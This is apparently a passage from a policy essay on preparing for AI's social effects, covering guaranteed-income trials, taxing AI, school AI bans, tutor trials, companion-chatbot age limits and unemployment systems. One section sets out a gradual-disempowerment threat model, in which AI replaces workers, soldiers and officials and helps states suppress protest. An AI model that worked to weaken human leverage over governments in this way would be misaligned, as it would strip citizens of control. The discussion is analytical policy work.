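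On work, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found a moderate reduction:

| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment |
| --- | --- |
| Share of people in the labour market | Down 4.1 percentage points |
| Hours worked | Down 1 to 2 hours a week |
| Yearly income, not counting the payments | Down about $1,800 |
| Quality of jobs | No improvement |
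| Average time without a job | Up 0.8 months, from 7.8 |

Participants' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in degrees or new businesses, and participants spent most of the extra time on leisure. Some supporters of basic income had hoped that people would use the money to study, start a business or hold out for a better job. But people who work less because they can afford to may still be better off, and the great majority of participants didn't stop working.

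Participants spent most of the money. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report that measured household spending rose by at least $300 a month, with the largest increases in housing, food and cars. The true increase was probably larger, because many people don't report everything they buy. After adjusting for this, Bartik and colleagues estimate that households spent 56 to 74 cents of each extra dollar. Households' savings rose a little, but so did their debts.

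The health results were disappointing. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security, but these soon faded. Participants used more hospital and dental care, yet their physical health didn't improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year.

These results are good evidence about giving extra money to young, low-paid people who can find work, but much weaker evidence about replacing the income of people who can't. The trial took place while wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly, so someone who worked less was usually turning down an available job. A payment can't discourage anyone from taking a job that AI has removed, so the main objection to basic income, that it makes people work less, weakens as work disappears.

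Other differences make the trial's results look too optimistic. Donors and a research grant paid for it, so nobody's taxes rose. A thousand people spread over 19 counties couldn't push up rents, but a payment to every tenant might. Participants also knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. And $1,000 a month can supplement a wage, but on its own it is less than the US government's 2025 poverty guideline for a single person. A much larger trial in a town that has lost its main employer would be more informative, though even there people could move away to find work.

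### Where would the money come from?

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply that there are about 276 million Americans in the population used to measure labour force participation, which is roughly everyone aged 16 or over. A basic income of $1,000 a month for all of them can be compared with the federal budget for the year to September 2025:

| Item | Amount per year |
| --- | --- |
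| Federal revenue | $5.2 trillion |
| Federal spending | $7.0 trillion |
| Cost of the basic income | $3.3 trillion |
| Revenue lost if wages, and the tax on them, fell by a fifth | $0.8 trillion |
| New money needed for both | $4.1 trillion |

The lost revenue is large because about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate in *The future of tax policy*. A government that waited for mass job loss before changing its tax system would have to spend the most just as its revenue fell.

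The $4.1 trillion overstates how much poorer taxpayers would be, because many would get much of the money back. A government could also replace some existing benefits or pay only people with low incomes. Paying $12,000 to each of the 10 million people in the economists' rapid scenario would cost only $120 billion, but officials would have to decide who qualified.

Growth could help too. The basic income would cost about 11% of today's national output. If the economy grew 3.5% a year until 2050, as economists expect in the rapid scenario, the same payment to the same number of people would cost less than 5%. But people who lived on it would be much poorer relative to everyone else. If the payment kept pace with the economy, it would still cost 11%. The economy would produce enough income to pay for it, but the government would have to tax whoever received that income.

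Korinek and Lockwood would start by taxing consumption. They favour taxing AI services when consumers buy them, for example through a token tax, which charges for each unit of text a model processes. They would exempt businesses, so the appliance maker would pay no tax when it uses AI to translate its manual, but its customers would pay tax on the appliance. For now, they advise against taxing robots or computing power, because this would discourage the investment that makes the economy richer. They would also tax monopoly profits and other returns above what is needed to attract investment. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic.

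Growiec and colleagues think the best thing to tax will change as AI improves. In the short run, a token tax might reduce inequality more than a general tax on capital, because so few people own AI companies. But in the long run, they expect AI software to become plentiful and physical capital to earn almost all the income. A token tax would then raise little, while a tax on capital, including computers and robots, could pay for a basic income.

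The two positions are compatible if a government taxes consumption first and capital later. Korinek and Lockwood themselves think governments may eventually need to tax AI systems that run companies and reinvest almost everything they earn. Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warns that AI could erode both labour income and human consumption as tax bases. The timing is difficult because the owners of capital will have more money to oppose the later tax.

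The data centre bill that Senator Ron Wyden released in October 2026 would tax capital straight away. It would charge operators an excise tax and end three tax breaks named in the Senate Finance Committee's announcement: faster write-offs for equipment, benefits for building in poorer areas, and research credits. Each $10 billion a year raised by the tax could fund payments of $12,000 each to about 830,000 people. The tax could therefore plausibly help displaced workers, but not fund a basic income for everyone. It would be easier to collect than a tax on software profits because data centres are large and hard to hide. But a high tax would give companies a reason to build their next data centres abroad.

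### Countries with no AI companies to tax

Capital taxes work less well in a country where foreigners own the AI. In Growiec and colleagues' model, income from foreign-owned capital leaves the country, so the government can't share it out. A country that raises capital taxes on its own may also drive investors away, which is why Growiec and colleagues stress international cooperation.

Taxing AI services where people buy them solves part of the problem. France could tax French customers' use of an American model, even if the company had no office in France. But this would not help a country whose workers served customers abroad. Suppose an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with an AI model running in Virginia. The Philippines loses the wages and the tax on them, while the bank, its customers and the AI company are all in the United States. The Philippines could tax the AI that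 its own residents use, but that tax might raise far less than the lost wages.

Powerful countries can also block such taxes. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Poorer countries have less bargaining power than Canada, and many lack a system for paying benefits. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection. An international fund could in principle tax AI profits and send money to countries that have lost work, but no existing body has the power to do this, and voters in rich countries may prefer to spend the money at home.

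### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in April 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that it calls for taxes on automated labour, direct payments to citizens, trials of a 32-hour week, and a public wealth fund that AI companies would help finance. The Decoder reports that it also calls for higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. OpenAI wants access to AI to be treated as a basic need, like literacy or electricity. Altman called the paper a starting point rather than a prescription.

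Anthropic ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it proposes giving Americans investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies, and letting them withdraw money to retrain or move. At about 10%, it proposes extending unemployment benefits and paying for basic needs once those benefits run out. If unemployment rose above any historical peak, it would consider a basic income, a public fund and new taxes, but it is "not yet ready to advocate" any of these.

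Anthropic also warns that some early measures could do harm later by strengthening the link between income and employment, which a society with few jobs might need to loosen. If jobs do become scarce, it expects to phase out some of these measures but make wage insurance more generous. Although Anthropic favours social policy for job loss, it accepts that this might not be enough. At about 10% unemployment, it would support government rules that slow how quickly businesses replace people, provided that the rules applied to every firm.

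Both companies would benefit if governments chose to share AI's profits later instead of limiting AI now. A public fund that owned AI shares would also give voters a reason to protect those companies from competition and regulation. If governments treated AI as a basic need, they might buy it for people who can't afford it, which would bring OpenAI more customers. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, and both companies name taxes they would have to pay. But neither proposal binds its company to anything, so laws that set the rates and distribute the money are worth much more than a promise to contribute.

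### Would people keep the power to secure these policies?

The hardest objection is that governments might stop providing for people they don't need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence the state by voting and protesting, but also because it needs them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that neglects its people today risks a weaker economy and a disloyal army. If AI replaced people in these roles, that risk would shrink, and AI might also help the state predict and stop protests. Elections could continue but have less and less influence on what the government does.

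Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to states that depend on oil revenue. Such a government can fund itself without taxing most citizens, so it has less reason to give them a say. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated. Both states spend heavily on their citizens, but those citizens can't choose their government. A token tax could also add to the danger by making the state depend more on AI companies and less on workers.

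The obvious reply is that people can vote for a share of the wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will still elect representatives and regulate AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) says that standard political theory also predicts displaced workers will support parties that favour redistribution. Pensioners are an encouraging example, because most do little or no paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. Norway shows that a democracy can also manage great resource wealth. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it saves the proceeds in a public fund.

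This reply assumes that elections remain fair, that officials and soldiers obey the winner, and that voters can tell what their government is doing. Kulveit and colleagues assume that all three depend heavily on the state's need for people, and that AI will replace officials and soldiers as well as office workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If people remain essential in even a few important jobs, they keep some leverage.

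The examples of pensioners and Norway don't fully answer the objection. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs its workers and their taxes. Nobody has seen a democracy in which most people's work had little value. The objection therefore undermines any plan that relies on future governments to be generous, though it doesn't show that redistribution will fail.

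Even a healthy democracy can reduce payments to its citizens. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend by about half because the state was short of money, and the state supreme court upheld the decision. A constitutional right to the payments would be harder to remove, though a government that no longer feared its citizens might ignore it.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that governments could distribute wealth and later withhold it. This is one reason they suggest giving each person a share of computing power. People could refuse to let others use their shares, much as workers can strike. One person's refusal would achieve little, so people would need something like a union to act together. They would also need courts willing to protect their shares. These protections would be easier to set up while employers and governments still need people's work.

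## What protects children and schools?

Rules about how children use AI are easier to justify than rules that keep a model from everyone. In schools, AI tutors seem to help when pupils spend planned time working with them, and to do little when pupils only have access. Several governments have chosen age limits for companion chatbots. These limits are access restrictions, so they count against the view that social policy should replace restrictions altogether, but there is no good evidence yet that they make children better off.

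Governments can limit AI for everyone, for one group or in one setting. When Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, the whole country lost the service. An age limit shuts out children but lets adults keep using the product. A school ban applies only at school, so a 13-year-old can still open a chatbot on the bus home. Narrower limits block fewer good uses, and the loss of good uses was the main objection to restricting the tools that put translators out of work.

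### New York's two bans

New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, weeks after Los Angeles had done the same. Education Week (2023) reported that the city was worried about cheating. By May the chancellor, David Banks, had admitted that ChatGPT caught the district off guard, and he was encouraging schools to use it.

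The city's block on ChatGPT was poorly suited to preventing cheating, because pupils could still have a chatbot write their essays at home. It kept ChatGPT out of lessons, where a teacher might notice it, but not out of homework. Having pupils write essays in class would have addressed cheating more directly.

In March 2026 New York City issued guidance for its 78,000 teachers that allowed some uses of AI, prohibited others and urged caution with the rest. More than 1,400 parents had called for a ban, according to Gothamist, but the new schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said the city could not let fear leave it "paralyzed". He and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a ban less than six months later.

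New York City currently has a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI at school through eighth grade, which pupils usually finish at about 14. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) puts the number affected at nearly 600,000, two-thirds of the total. High schools may run five pilots with at most 50,000 students, and all their students will have access to classes on AI twice a year. Companion chatbots are banned in every grade. Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, reported that the policy exempts assistive technology for disabled pupils and English learners, and bans teachers from using AI for grading. Days before term, Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) noted that the city still hadn't clarified which tools the moratorium covered. Los Angeles announced its own moratorium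 the same week, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

This ban is better than the one in 2023 because it has an end date and will be reviewed by a coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts. But the reviewers will struggle to measure its effect because it covers every elementary and middle school in the district. If the city had paused AI in a random half of these schools, it could have compared the two halves a year later.

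### Three trials of AI tutors

How much pupils lose from a school ban depends on how much they would have learned with AI. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results, expressed in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half of 48 maths classes to use the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini model. Teachers set the goals of each lesson, wrote opening prompts, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the maths tests. Stronger pupils gained more. A pupil one standard deviation (SD) above average gained an estimated 0.45 SD, compared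 with an estimated 0.06 SD for a pupil one SD below average.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied pupils in Tennessee who were behind in maths and attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, pupils practised on the website Khan Academy with access to Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints but not answers. Their gains were about what earlier research predicts for Khan Academy without AI. Pupils messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan's *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* instead emphasises a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimate for a full year of active participation. That is a fair figure for the whole programme, but it doesn't show that the AI contributed anything.

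In the third trial, at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI tutor to their course websites (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 SD lower and participation in online course activities 0.90 SD lower. The estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't been to university.

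| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who took part | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils behind in maths in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One term |
| Place of the AI | Part of half the maths lessons | Optional help during set practice time | Optional help on the course website |
| Use | 69% had at least 12 hours | The median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
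| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Teacher-led practice, often with other software | Similar courses without the tutor |
| Outcome | Independent maths test | District maths test | Final course grades |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

The Maryland result is hard to take at face value. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only 15% of students used the tutor. Across all courses, grades fell by an average of 0.29 SD. If the students who used the tutor accounted for all of that, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 SD on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%. That is not believable, especially since about 40% of them used it only once. Perhaps the instructors who got the tutor taught differently because of it, or perhaps they happened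 to be stricter markers, which is quite possible with only 30 instructors. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutors damage learning, but better evidence that most students will ignore a tutor added to a website.

### How much depends on the teacher?

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) offers the best support for the explanation that AI helps when teachers direct it. The researchers helped instructors build their own AI tools, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview, and randomly chose which classes would get them a term early. In the trial of 7,200 students, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD. But no group received a ready-made tutor, so the trial can't show that the instructors' designs made the difference.

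Teachers had some part in the less successful trials too. In Tennessee they supervised the sessions, and in Maryland they chose the course materials the tutor could draw on. The Maryland teachers could also set the tutor to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one, but only two had that setting on at the end of the term.

Some experiments found gains with no teacher in charge. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic in supervised sessions. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 0.27 SD higher on an unaided test, and the gain was still there a week later. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found a gain of 0.23 SD from an AI tutor in an experiment with 334 university students. Students with unrestricted access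 did better than those who had to read on their own first.

In all these successes, students sat down to study and used the tool, which rarely happens by itself. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues report in *Access is Not Enough* that nearly half of the elementary pupils left to use an AI reading platform independently never used it, although their schools had set time aside. A teacher can change this by planning lessons around the tool, and advice on using it well may help too. In an experiment with a university's own chatbot, Gallegos found that such advice raised final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. Teacher-led use therefore probably explains much of Sierra Leone's result, mainly because it got pupils to do the work.

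Teachers can also use AI badly. FutureEd reports on a trial in which students felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI assistant, and students of the weaker teachers scored lower on final exams. The researchers suspect that some teachers let the AI do their work.

Other differences between the three trials also matter. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so an AI tutor may have helped more there. The classes with Gemini also got tablets or computers and a new lesson format, and eight weeks may be too short for the novelty to wear off. In Tennessee, many pupils in the comparison group already had good practice software. To isolate the teacher's role, researchers would need to give the same tutor to similar classes in the same schools and let teachers lead its use in only half of those classes.

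The Sierra Leone pupils were in grades 7 and 8, which New York's moratorium covers. Pupils lose little from the moratorium if the city's schools would otherwise have just made an AI tutor available, but they lose more if teachers would have built lessons around it. Unguided access can also harm learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it, while a version that gave only guidance avoided the harm. For teenagers, rules about how schools use AI therefore look better than either free access or a complete ban. A pause is easier to defend for younger children, because there is much less evidence about them.

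### Companion chatbots and loneliness

A companion chatbot is one that people treat as a friend, partner or confidant. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most young people who use AI as a companion also have friends. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

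OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (October 2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. That figure includes both children who ask for help with fractions and children who confide in a chatbot every night, so it is a poor measure of how many are at risk.

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. We would see this even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, as long as lonely people were more likely to try them. Suppose 50 of 100 lonely teenagers use a chatbot as a friend, and so do 20 of 100 who aren't lonely. Then 71% of users are lonely, compared with 38% of non-users. Something else, such as moving to a new town, could also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. Or chatbots may make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with friends.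 A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, as Gallup's researchers acknowledge.

A 2025 experiment by OpenAI and MIT left open whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. Researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier at the end, but participants largely chose how much to use ChatGPT, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. A better test would randomly assign some willing users to spend a month without their AI companion.

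Legislators can act before researchers know how chatbots affect loneliness. Some parents have sued companies over conversations that they say encouraged their children to harm themselves. A company can prevent a chatbot from encouraging suicide without knowing how chatbots affect the average teenager.

### Age limits and design duties

California regulates how companion chatbots behave but doesn't bar children from using them. Under a law in force since January 2026, companies must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue. The knowledge requirement weakens the law,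 because a company that never asks about age has fewer duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025, saying it might amount to a complete ban on minors using these products.

Australia restricts content by age. Its online-safety codes have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Services that can produce sexual material, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, must keep it from under-18s, which may require them to check users' ages. A 15-year-old can still talk to a chatbot that doesn't produce such material.

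Bills in the US Congress would go further. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and make companies verify every user's age. Companies couldn't rely on a birth date the user types in. The CHAT Act would also require age checks but would let minors use companions with a parent's consent. Both bills, like those on AI and jobs, will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027.

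Character.AI, a popular companion service, has already imposed a limit much like the GUARD Act's. In November 2025, after several families had sued it, the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, but still let them use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so the limit hurt its business less than it would have hurt a service that depends on teenagers.

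### Evasion and privacy

Age limits that rely on honesty don't keep many children out. ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13, but a child can get past a birth-date box by typing an earlier year.

Stricter age checks lead some people to get around them or switch to other sites. When Britain began to require age checks for pornography and some other harmful content in July 2025, the company Proton reported that British sign-ups for its VPN, a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by more than 1,400%. Many of these customers may have been adults who didn't want to show identification, so we can't tell from this figure how many children evaded the checks. In American states that required age checks for pornography, David Lang and colleagues found in 2025 that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a rival that didn't comply rose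 by 48%. The same could happen with companion chatbots. If the well-known services exclude teenagers, some will move to obscure ones with weaker safeguards, and a few will run an open-weight model at home.

Age checks mostly intrude on the privacy of adults, because a service has to check everyone to find the children. Suppose a companion service has 20 million users, of whom 2 million are minors, and estimates ages from face photographs. If it mistakes 5% of the adults for children, 900,000 adults have to show identification or lose access. Someone then has to store or delete those documents safely. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's system and might have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Many of those users had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. A leak from a companion service would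 be worse, because it might connect people's names to years of intimate conversations.

Another California law could reduce this problem. From January 2027, whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the user's age, and the device will share only the user's age bracket with apps, so apps will have much less need to collect documents. But the system depends on parents entering the right age and on children not borrowing someone else's phone.

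### Avoidance or access restriction?

New York's school ban is what Bernardi and colleagues call an avoidance measure. It makes one use of the model less likely but leaves the model as widely available as before. The ban is consistent with the argument for social policy, which always included school rules. California's break reminders are neither social policy nor an access restriction, because they change the product itself.

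Age limits are different because they restrict access. The GUARD Act, for example, would stop minors from using a product at all. If such limits protect children, they are a counterexample to the strong form of the argument, which holds that social policy should replace access restrictions. Calling the limits "avoidance" would get around this only by redefining the argument's terms. They do fit the weak form, in which social policy and access restrictions work together.

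They also avoid many of the problems that make access restrictions unsuitable for job loss. A company can at least try to tell a child from an adult, and adults can still use the product, although they lose some privacy. A limit that keeps out only half of children might still prevent a good deal of harm, unless the children who get around it are the ones most at risk. They may well be, because a lonely teenager who depends on a chatbot has the strongest reason to look for another.

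Researchers could test whether Character.AI's age limit helps by comparing users just under 18 with those just over, much as Hyman and colleagues did with the age-50 cutoff for wage insurance. If the 17-year-olds who lost their companions are no less lonely or distressed than the 18-year-olds who kept them, it will be hard to justify making every adult prove their age.

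## Can governments prepare in time?

Governments can support displaced workers in time only if they build the payment systems before they need them. The US Congress voted money within weeks in 2020, when the shock was sudden and obvious. It did much less when job losses built up over years and hurt only some people, as job losses from AI have so far. Replacing a state's old benefit system takes two to seven years, whereas keeping an AI model closed delays wider access to its capabilities by a few months.

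### Towns that lost jobs to imports

After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, cheap imports of furniture, textiles and electronics closed many American factories. *How the China Trade Shock Impacted U.S. Manufacturing Workers and Labor Markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that these imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs by 2007. The loss was modest for the whole country but devastating for towns that depended on one industry.

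Congress had created Trade Adjustment Assistance for such workers almost 40 years earlier, but its spending didn't grow in line with the losses. In the 2013 study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, each extra $1,000 of imports per worker cut an area's wages by about $549 a year per working-age adult and raised government payments by $58 per resident. Since about two-thirds of residents are of working age, the payments made up for roughly a sixth of the lost wages.

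The harm also persisted after Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that employment and incomes in exposed areas were still depressed in 2019. For every 100 manufacturing jobs that imports eliminated in an area, about 86 fewer people there had any job.

By 2013, shops, healthcare and other services had added as many jobs as these areas had lost in factories, but most of the original workers hadn't recovered. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) report in *Places versus People* that the new jobs went almost entirely to young adults and immigrants taking their first US jobs. Most of the existing factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, with weaker pay growth. An official who tracked only the total number of jobs would have thought the problem was over.

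AEI's *You Autor Know* cautions that this research compares places with one another and doesn't measure the overall effect of trade with China. That limitation matters for judging whether the trade was worthwhile, but much less for judging whether aid reached the places that lost most.

The import shock shows that a law is not enough if its funding doesn't grow with the damage. More than half of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from fewer young people entering the industry, which resembles AI's early effects. AI may be easier to adapt to because many of the exposed jobs are in cities with plenty of graduates and a mix of industries, and such places coped better with imports. But Chinese competition levelled off after about a decade, while AI may keep improving and take over the jobs that displaced workers move into.

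### A fast law and slow payments

In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, new unemployment claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. Congress passed the CARES Act on 27 March, and nearly all the states had signed up to its new benefits within two days. Paying them took longer, as the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) found:

| New benefit | Who could get it | Average time from the law to a state's first payment |
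| --- | --- | --- |
| An extra $600 a week | Anyone receiving unemployment benefits | 25 days |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Self-employed people and others whom regular benefits exclude | 38 days |
| Up to 13 extra weeks | People who had used up their regular benefits | 50 days |

The fastest state took 3 days to set up one of these benefits, and the slowest took 111. Many people waited longer than the averages, because states still had a backlog to clear after their first payment.

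The expansion still did a lot of good. Evermore (2026) reports in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* that the benefits totaled $850 billion and went to 53 million people. According to official figures cited by Fortune (2026), they kept at least 4.7 million people out of poverty.

The Government Accountability Office (2023), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits. The Labor Department thinks this is too high. By spring 2023, states had reported recovering only $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments. Some states had to stop all payments for a time while they worked out how to block false claims, which also hurt honest claimants.

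Old computer systems were a major cause of the delays. Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021) reports that states with modern systems set up the new programmes "significantly faster". Better management may explain some of that difference, since better-run agencies are more likely to have updated their systems.

A presidential order didn't solve the problem. When the $600 supplement expired and Congress couldn't agree on a replacement, President Trump announced a new payment on 8 August 2020. Fewer than half of the states had started paying it by 5 September, when the money ran out.

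Many states are still unprepared. Nextgov's *States need federal standards for tech used in unemployment programs, GAO says* (2023) reported that 34 of 53 states and territories still relied on outdated unemployment technology, and that replacing it was costing individual states an estimated $35 million to $85 million. *Building Resilience* (2025), a Labor Department plan, reported that states made only 69.1% of first payments on time in fiscal year 2023, against a standard of 87%. NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* describes how the number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell over the past year in parts of the Southeast and Midwest, even as hiring slowed.

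Federal support for repairs has also shrunk. Congress set aside $2 billion in 2021 and later halved it. Axios' *White House cuts aid for state unemployment systems* (2025) reported that the administration was cancelling $400 million of what remained, while 18 states were in the middle of updates. The Labor Department said states had squandered the grants. States had spent only $2 million of the $204 million in technology money by the end of 2024, but a former official who ran the programme said they were still planning and buying their new systems.

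Keeping the outdated systems looks like a false economy. Replacing all 34 at $85 million each would cost about $2.9 billion, less than 3% of the lowest estimate of pandemic fraud. New systems wouldn't have stopped most of that fraud, but they would pay for themselves if they prevented a small share of similar losses in the next crisis.

The pandemic showed that Congress can approve money quickly but that delivering it is harder. Congress may not act as quickly on AI. In March 2020 the crisis was obvious and workers were clearly not to blame for losing their jobs, whereas economists still disagree about whether AI caused the fall in hiring.

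### Prospects after the 2026 elections

A president can restrict a few AI companies almost single-handedly, whereas preparing society takes legislation, money and many agencies. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say preparing is difficult because procedures and opportunities to block a policy have accumulated over decades. They add that restrictions are "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

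Their examples are mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, where defence involves hospitals, power companies and laboratories. Preparing for job loss takes less coordination, since much of the money can go through the existing unemployment system, but it may take far more money. These preparations are also easy to undo, as the administration showed when it cancelled the states' technology grants without a new law.

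Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that strong AI legislation now looks much more likely. The morning after the vote, he thought the party might win 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can also veto bills. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

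Trump's White House has pushed to speed up AI, according to a column by the journalist Casey Newton summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). That stance is a bigger obstacle to licensing AI models than to paying unemployed people. Trump signed the CARES Act in 2020 and an extension of its unemployment benefits that December. But those benefits came during a national emergency, and his current administration has since cut funding for the system that would deliver future ones.

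The election also seems to have advanced restrictions more than social policy. Voters approved over 30 local measures to limit data centres, and the bill that Hashim expects in early 2027 would regulate frontier models. Congress could therefore pass a law on frontier models and still leave unemployment insurance as it is. But in the column that Newsroom America summarises, Newton recalls that years of anger at social media companies never led Congress to regulate them meaningfully.

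Two routes are more promising than a large new federal programme. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, points out that the new Democratic majority will have more power in spending negotiations. It could use that power to restore the technology grants, which are small by federal standards. States can also act alone, because they run the benefit systems. A governor who started replacing one in January 2027 might have the new system working by 2029, though a slow project could take until 2034.

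### Could early job losses make later repair harder?

Bernardi and colleagues worry that some AI risks are path-dependent, meaning that even a temporary failure to act can cause permanent damage. Their example is that a major labour disruption could lead to hardship and unrest, which might be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

They don't offer evidence for this, but the import shock gives it some support. Autor and colleagues report that voters in exposed areas turned towards right-wing Republicans, and that moderate Democrats often lost. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 then raised consumer prices without bringing the promised growth in factory jobs, yet voters in the communities the tariffs protected became more likely to support Trump. Neglect helped create support for a remedy that didn't work, though it didn't make the country ungovernable. Similarly, a county that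 had lost its accounting jobs to AI could ban data centres, but local firms could still use models that run elsewhere.

The pandemic suggests that fast payments can prevent much of this damage. Where payments stalled, people became desperate. Callers threatened staff at state agencies, and someone threw a Molotov cocktail into a worker's car. But most people got their money, and unemployment fell from almost 15% in April 2020 to below 4% by the end of 2021. It fell so fast partly because many employers reopened, which won't happen if software has replaced the staff.

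Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more hopeful about democracy. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he argues that if AI causes widespread pain to most voters, the government will have to respond, though it will respond better with a plan than in a backlash. His argument depends on the pain reaching most voters. Imports hurt a minority, who waited many years for a response. AI has so far mainly hurt people in their early twenties, who are also a minority and vote less than their parents. If AI eventually weakened people's hold over the state, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, even a majority might not be able to force a response.

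### When several moderate harms combine

Barak thinks that if AI does turn out very badly, the likeliest reason is not one catastrophe but what he calls a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up. He sketches one way this could happen:

1. People blame AI for large job losses, and public opinion turns against it.
2. Data centre construction slows, and companies save their scarce computing for the richest customers.
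3. Terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack.
4. The US government panics and stops the public from using new models, which then serve only AI labs and national security.
5. China begins a secret programme of its own.
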